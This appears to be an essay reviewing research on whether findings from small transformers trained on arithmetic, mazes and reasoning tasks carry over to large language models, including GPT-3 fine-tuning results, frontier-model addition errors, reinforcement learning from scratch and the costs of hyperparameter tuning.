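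Accuracy is still not enough to tell what a network computes. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers, and all of them reached perfect accuracy on the same data. Removing the second attention layer made no difference to some networks but reduced the accuracy of others to almost zero. Only the networks that needed both layers could sort much longer lists. The rest failed even on short lists of consecutive numbers, which almost never appeared in training or in random tests.

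Evidence on whether other networks learn a carry rule is mixed. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that transformers doing five-digit addition treat adding digits, making a carry and using it as separate subtasks. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) finds that networks master the highest digit of a sum first, the opposite of what someone learning column addition would do. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites earlier work in which small transformers learned the carries in multiplication last and least steadily. The last two findings don't rule out a carry rule in the trained network, because a network need not learn the parts of a procedure in the order it uses them.

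Examining a model's parameters would give more conclusive evidence. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 280 parameters on shallow logical expressions. Training produced parameter values that a person can interpret, and a proof guarantees that the construction evaluates expressions of any length correctly. Ito, Puri and colleagues designed the architecture for this kind of problem, whereas Lee and colleagues used a standard transformer and judged it only by its answers.

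The multiplication networks write more working for longer numbers because the format requires it. Large reasoning models have no fixed format, but they also tend to write more as training goes on. In January 2025 Papailiopoulos conjectured that their written reasoning gets longer because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, rewards long reasoning. The experiments on small transformers do not test this conjecture. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) adds a complication by reporting that answers also get longer on problems the model already solves, where extra reasoning can do little to improve accuracy.

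## Whether small-model findings hold in large models

Findings from small transformers apply to large models only if premise 3 is true, that some abilities and failures appear at both sizes. A finding can carry over in three ways: the large model may fail where the small one does, it may benefit from the same change, or a measured number, such as how many examples a model needs, may be the same for both. A matching number would be the strongest evidence, but it is the rarest. A shared failure is the weakest, because the two models may fail for different reasons.

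### The arithmetic formats on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Papailiopoulos's group first tested larger models in the 2023 addition paper. Lee and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on addition problems and Shakespeare. The model had 85 million parameters, eight times as many as NanoGPT, and outperformed it in both the plain and the detailed format. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 improved the results further.

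They then fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-3, meaning that they trained the pretrained models further on a narrow task. Each model got 1,000 examples in one format. Before this, none of them got more than 2 percent right. Afterwards the scores, in percent, were:

| Model, largest first | Task | Plain | Reversed | Short steps | Detailed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci | addition | 34.0 | 80.9 | 88.7 | 99.5 |
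| Curie | addition | 1.4 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 99.7 |
| Ada | addition | 0.3 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 99.8 |
| Davinci | subtraction | 84.8 | 66.0 | 15.4 | 99.5 |
| Curie | subtraction | 24.1 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 92.5 |
| Ada | subtraction | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 81.5 |

Detailed steps helped every model on both tasks, as they had helped NanoGPT. Reversing the digits helped all three models add but made them worse at subtraction, whereas it had helped NanoGPT with both. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to unlearn the ordinary way of writing arithmetic. They had seen something similar in NanoGPT, which learned four-digit sums fastest in the format it had already learned for three-digit sums. A small model can therefore show this interference too, if it has first been trained on a different format.

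Unlearning doesn't explain why reversal helped the same models add. Perhaps Davinci had more accuracy to lose on subtraction, since it did much better on subtraction than on addition in the plain format. The reversed examples presumably also kept the dollar signs that had exaggerated the advantage of reversal in NanoGPT.

One negative result also carried over. Detailed steps had barely helped NanoGPT compute sines, and in Davinci they did slightly worse than the plain format. The numbers are harder to compare, because Lee and colleagues could afford only 1,000 examples per format and so could not see where GPT-3's accuracy would jump. They write that it "remains uncertain" whether all their findings extend to the models in practical use.

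### Length transfer after pretraining

Cai and colleagues repeated some of their length-transfer experiments on SmolLM-360M, an openly released model pretrained on text and code. It has 360 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Training on longer problems in a related task again helped the model add numbers longer than those in its addition training. The control task, copying the first number of a longer sum, again did not help.

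Small networks trained from scratch on string copying alone could not copy strings longer than those in training, but SmolLM, a larger pretrained model, copied strings well beyond its fine-tuning lengths without any helper task. The difference could come from SmolLM's pretraining, its size or both.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned copies of SmolLM saved between steps 160,000 and 2.56 million of its pretraining. The later copies handled longer problems in reversed addition and in finding the shortest path through a maze. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored close to zero on reversed addition, and the maze tokens were new to it. All the copies had the same size and design, so the improvement came from further pretraining. The experiment doesn't show which part of the text or code was responsible, but it suggests that ordinary pretraining supplies something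 useful for length generalization that a network trained only on sums doesn't get.

### Addition in frontier models

In February 2026, researchers at Google published *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven systems on addition. The researchers gave each system 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Six were models from 2024 and 2025 working without code, and the seventh was Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code.

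All six models became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Across all lengths, the models gave 17,971 wrong answers, about a quarter of all their answers. Two kinds of mistake account for most of these errors.

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers with one shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. In a close carry error, a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or the column adds up to 10 and the model doesn't carry.

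| Model | Most digits in one token | Errors of these two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3 | 87.9 percent |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 77.5 percent |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 62.9 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4 percent |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6 percent |

Carry errors are roughly independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, it solves a sum containing *n* close carries with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a 100-digit sum has around 20. A model that gets 1 percent of them wrong would solve 82 percent of such sums, while one that gets 5 percent wrong would solve 36 percent. The formula fits Gemma well and some of the other models less closely.

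These errors partly match those of the small networks. The self-improving networks typically dropped digits or got a digit wrong by one. A missed carry makes a digit wrong by one, and dropping a digit from one number misaligns its remaining digits. But NanoGPT dropped a digit from both numbers, so its answer was too short. Some of the frontier models made the opposite error and wrote answers thousands of digits long.

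The causes of the errors match less well. GPT-5 reads numbers in groups of three digits, with any remainder in a shorter group, and it was more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted it by one. Uneven groups cannot cause errors in a network that reads one character at a time. They explain only part of the large models' errors, though, because the models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall.

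It is also unclear whether the frontier models are failing at length generalization, because outsiders don't know what lengths their training data covered. NanoGPT failed as soon as the numbers were longer than those in its training data, while the frontier models' accuracy declined gradually and sometimes rose again at greater lengths.

### Multiplication, with and without help

In February 2025 Papailiopoulos said that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, could not multiply numbers of more than a few digits. That is no longer true of the best models. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated on 15 June 2026, gave each model seven multiplication problems, five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including those for 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. Models could have seen that problem in training, so random numbers would make a better test.

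Multiplication without written steps is still hard for large models, and of all the arithmetic findings, this one has carried over best. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve more than 90 percent of three-digit multiplications without such steps, but five-digit ones are beyond frontier models. The models with perfect scores in the informal test presumably worked the problems out in text first. Small networks have the same weakness, and written steps help them too.

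Code execution removes most of the difficulty of addition. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python script and was far more accurate than the models without code. Bie and colleagues found that its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result incorrectly. This is good enough for someone who needs a sum done, but it doesn't show whether the network itself has learned to add.

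### Reinforcement learning from scratch

Frontier reasoning models get much of their training from reinforcement learning, which the addition experiments do not use. Two other groups have applied it to models they trained from scratch.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained transformers with 100 million parameters on computer-generated word problems, such as counting the animals in several zoos. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The main score was pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves with every step correct in at least one of 128 attempts.

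On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning made the model's first attempt more reliable but never raised pass@128. The model was only using its existing abilities more consistently. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 percent. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain a disagreement over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. Researchers who found no new abilities had tested mathematics and coding, which pretraining covers heavily, while those who found large gains had used tasks that pretraining barely covers. This explanation fits results from other models, but a prediction tested in one of those models would be stronger evidence.

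They also measured how much pretraining data about a new kind of story a model needs before reinforcement learning can extend a skill to it. When simple examples of the new kind made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data or less, the skill did not transfer. At 1 percent, it transferred even to problems with 20 operations.

Applying that threshold to a large model would be risky. One percent of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is 100 million tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 1 percent would be 100 billion, and 100 million would be 0.001 percent. The threshold could depend on either the share or the absolute amount, and an experiment with one size of corpus can't show which.

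In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on the same mixtures of open mathematical data, which included worked solutions in several formats. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on grade-school maths problems. At both sizes, the model soon wrote nearly all its answers in a single format, and its accuracy rose.

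Which format took over depended on model size. The smaller models usually produced a simple style of computer code, while the larger ones usually produced ordinary language. A lab that had trained only the smaller model would have correctly predicted that one format takes over in larger models, but would have predicted the wrong format. The format also depended on the data, even at 150 million parameters, where doubling the amount of one dataset in the mixture made the model settle on a less accurate format and lowered its overall accuracy.

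### Whether reasoning needs a minimum size

If some abilities appear only in large models, experiments on small ones cannot explain them. In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, Hsiao and Dutta (2025) report a size threshold for reasoning. They tested 23 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on common-sense questions and logical deductions. Performance improved markedly at about 1.6 billion parameters, except in the OpenELM family, whose largest models have 3 billion.

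The models differ in much more than size. For proof by contradiction, Hsiao and Dutta place the gap between 1.5 and 1.6 billion parameters, which is between the largest GPT-2, from 2019, and Stable LM 2, from 2024. Stable LM 2 has only 7 percent more parameters, but it has a newer design and different training data. The prompts for the GPT-2 models also had three worked examples instead of eight, because those models cannot take in as much text. These are confounds of the kind described in premise 1, so the comparison can't show that size caused the difference.

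Hsiao and Dutta also fine-tuned six of the smallest models, none with more than 355 million parameters, on examples of deduction. The models improved substantially on the four of the six rules that have short chains of reasoning. For these rules, they had mainly lacked suitable training. The result leaves open whether longer chains, such as proof by contradiction, need a larger model. Training one design at several sizes on the same data would be a fairer test.

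### What generated tasks leave out

Sums and mazes have one right answer and a clear measure of difficulty, unlike most of what people ask language models to do. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for abstract problems or for tasks that combine several skills. Even within mathematics, findings about addition may not apply to other problems. Bie and colleagues point out that AI systems won medals at international competitions while still making mistakes in long addition. Someone who correctly explained those mistakes might therefore still know little about how the same systems find a proof.

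Aditi Raghunathan defends simplified settings, which she calls "spherical cows" after the physicists' joke about oversimplified models. In her 2025 talk abstract, she argues that qualities such as creativity and adaptability are too messy and subjective for real-world benchmarks to capture, but that small constructed examples can isolate one aspect of them. In her group's examples, training a model to predict one token at a time led to less varied and less original outputs than methods that predict several tokens together.

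Her best evidence is the OLMo-1B test, which confirmed a simplified model's prediction that longer pretraining can harm later fine-tuning. Most researchers would not have expected longer pretraining to do harm. Papailiopoulos's tests on GPT-3 have the same form but gave more mixed results. Neither case shows that a small model can predict the size of an effect or the point at which it begins.

The MOSS workshops are also devoted to small experiments. The 2026 call for papers limits models in the main track to 3 billion parameters and suggests a ceiling of 10²⁰ operations per run. That ceiling is about 1,700 times the compute used in the illustrative NanoGPT run. A second track accepts only work that others can reproduce in a free Google Colab notebook within 12 hours.

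### What careful tuning costs

Small models are also sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. A poor choice can hide a real effect or create a false one.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured the problem using scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Earlier researchers had found these laws unreliable in small models. Lourie and colleagues recovered them in models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after extensive tuning. They got no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256.

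At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A 73 percent chance of finding a good combination therefore takes 16 random tries on the smaller model but only 4 on the larger one.

A small lab has enough compute for some of this. The smallest models train in under an hour on one processor, so 256 runs take less than eleven days. If data grow in proportion to model size, the compute for a run grows with the square of that size. By that rule, 256 runs at each of the four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters take about a third as much compute as a single run of a billion-parameter model.

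Tuning every condition separately, with 256 combinations for each run, would stretch the earlier example of a hundred conditions from three and a half days to nearly two and a half years. Lourie and colleagues were trying to predict the loss precisely, but most experiments don't need that much tuning, because a large effect can show up even with rough tuning. Still, the estimate of three and a half days assumes that the experimenter already has good settings.

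Even with good tuning, the predictions reach only so far. The scaling law has the form

loss = *E* + *A*/*p*ᵃ + *B*/*d*ᵇ,

where *p* is the number of parameters, *d* is the amount of data, and training runs determine the other values. As *p* and *d* grow, the last two terms shrink and the prediction approaches *E*, the loss that remains however large the model gets. In small models those two terms are still large, so the runs contain little information about *E*. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs and got widely different values of *E*. Their predictions worked over about a tenfold increase in size but became unreliable further out.

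Lourie and colleagues also tried the method on an old question, whether a transformer's normalization layers should come before or after its main operations. The field took nearly three years to settle on putting them before. Their experiments reached the same answer with about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. The result was not entirely clear-cut, because when each design had its own value of *E*, the curves suggested that putting the layers after would eventually perform better at sizes beyond those tested. They also knew the accepted answer in advance, so a question that is still open would be a harder test.

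All of this concerns changes to the model while the data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have similar abilities, but that holds only if the models are trained on the same data. Most of Papailiopoulos's addition experiments change the order of the digits, the written steps or the balance of carries in the data, so the encouraging findings about scaling laws do not cover them.

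Tuning also affects experiments that compare datasets. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* reports that AI companies routinely use small models to choose data for large ones, and that minor changes to the training settings can reverse the choice. Each dataset may need different settings, so using the same ones for all of them may not be a fair comparison. The paper proposes training the small models with a lower learning rate, which needs no extra compute. Across 23 datasets, the resulting rankings agreed closely with those from large, fully tuned runs. Those datasets were for pretraining language models, and it is not known whether the same remedy works for comparing different ways of writing a sum.
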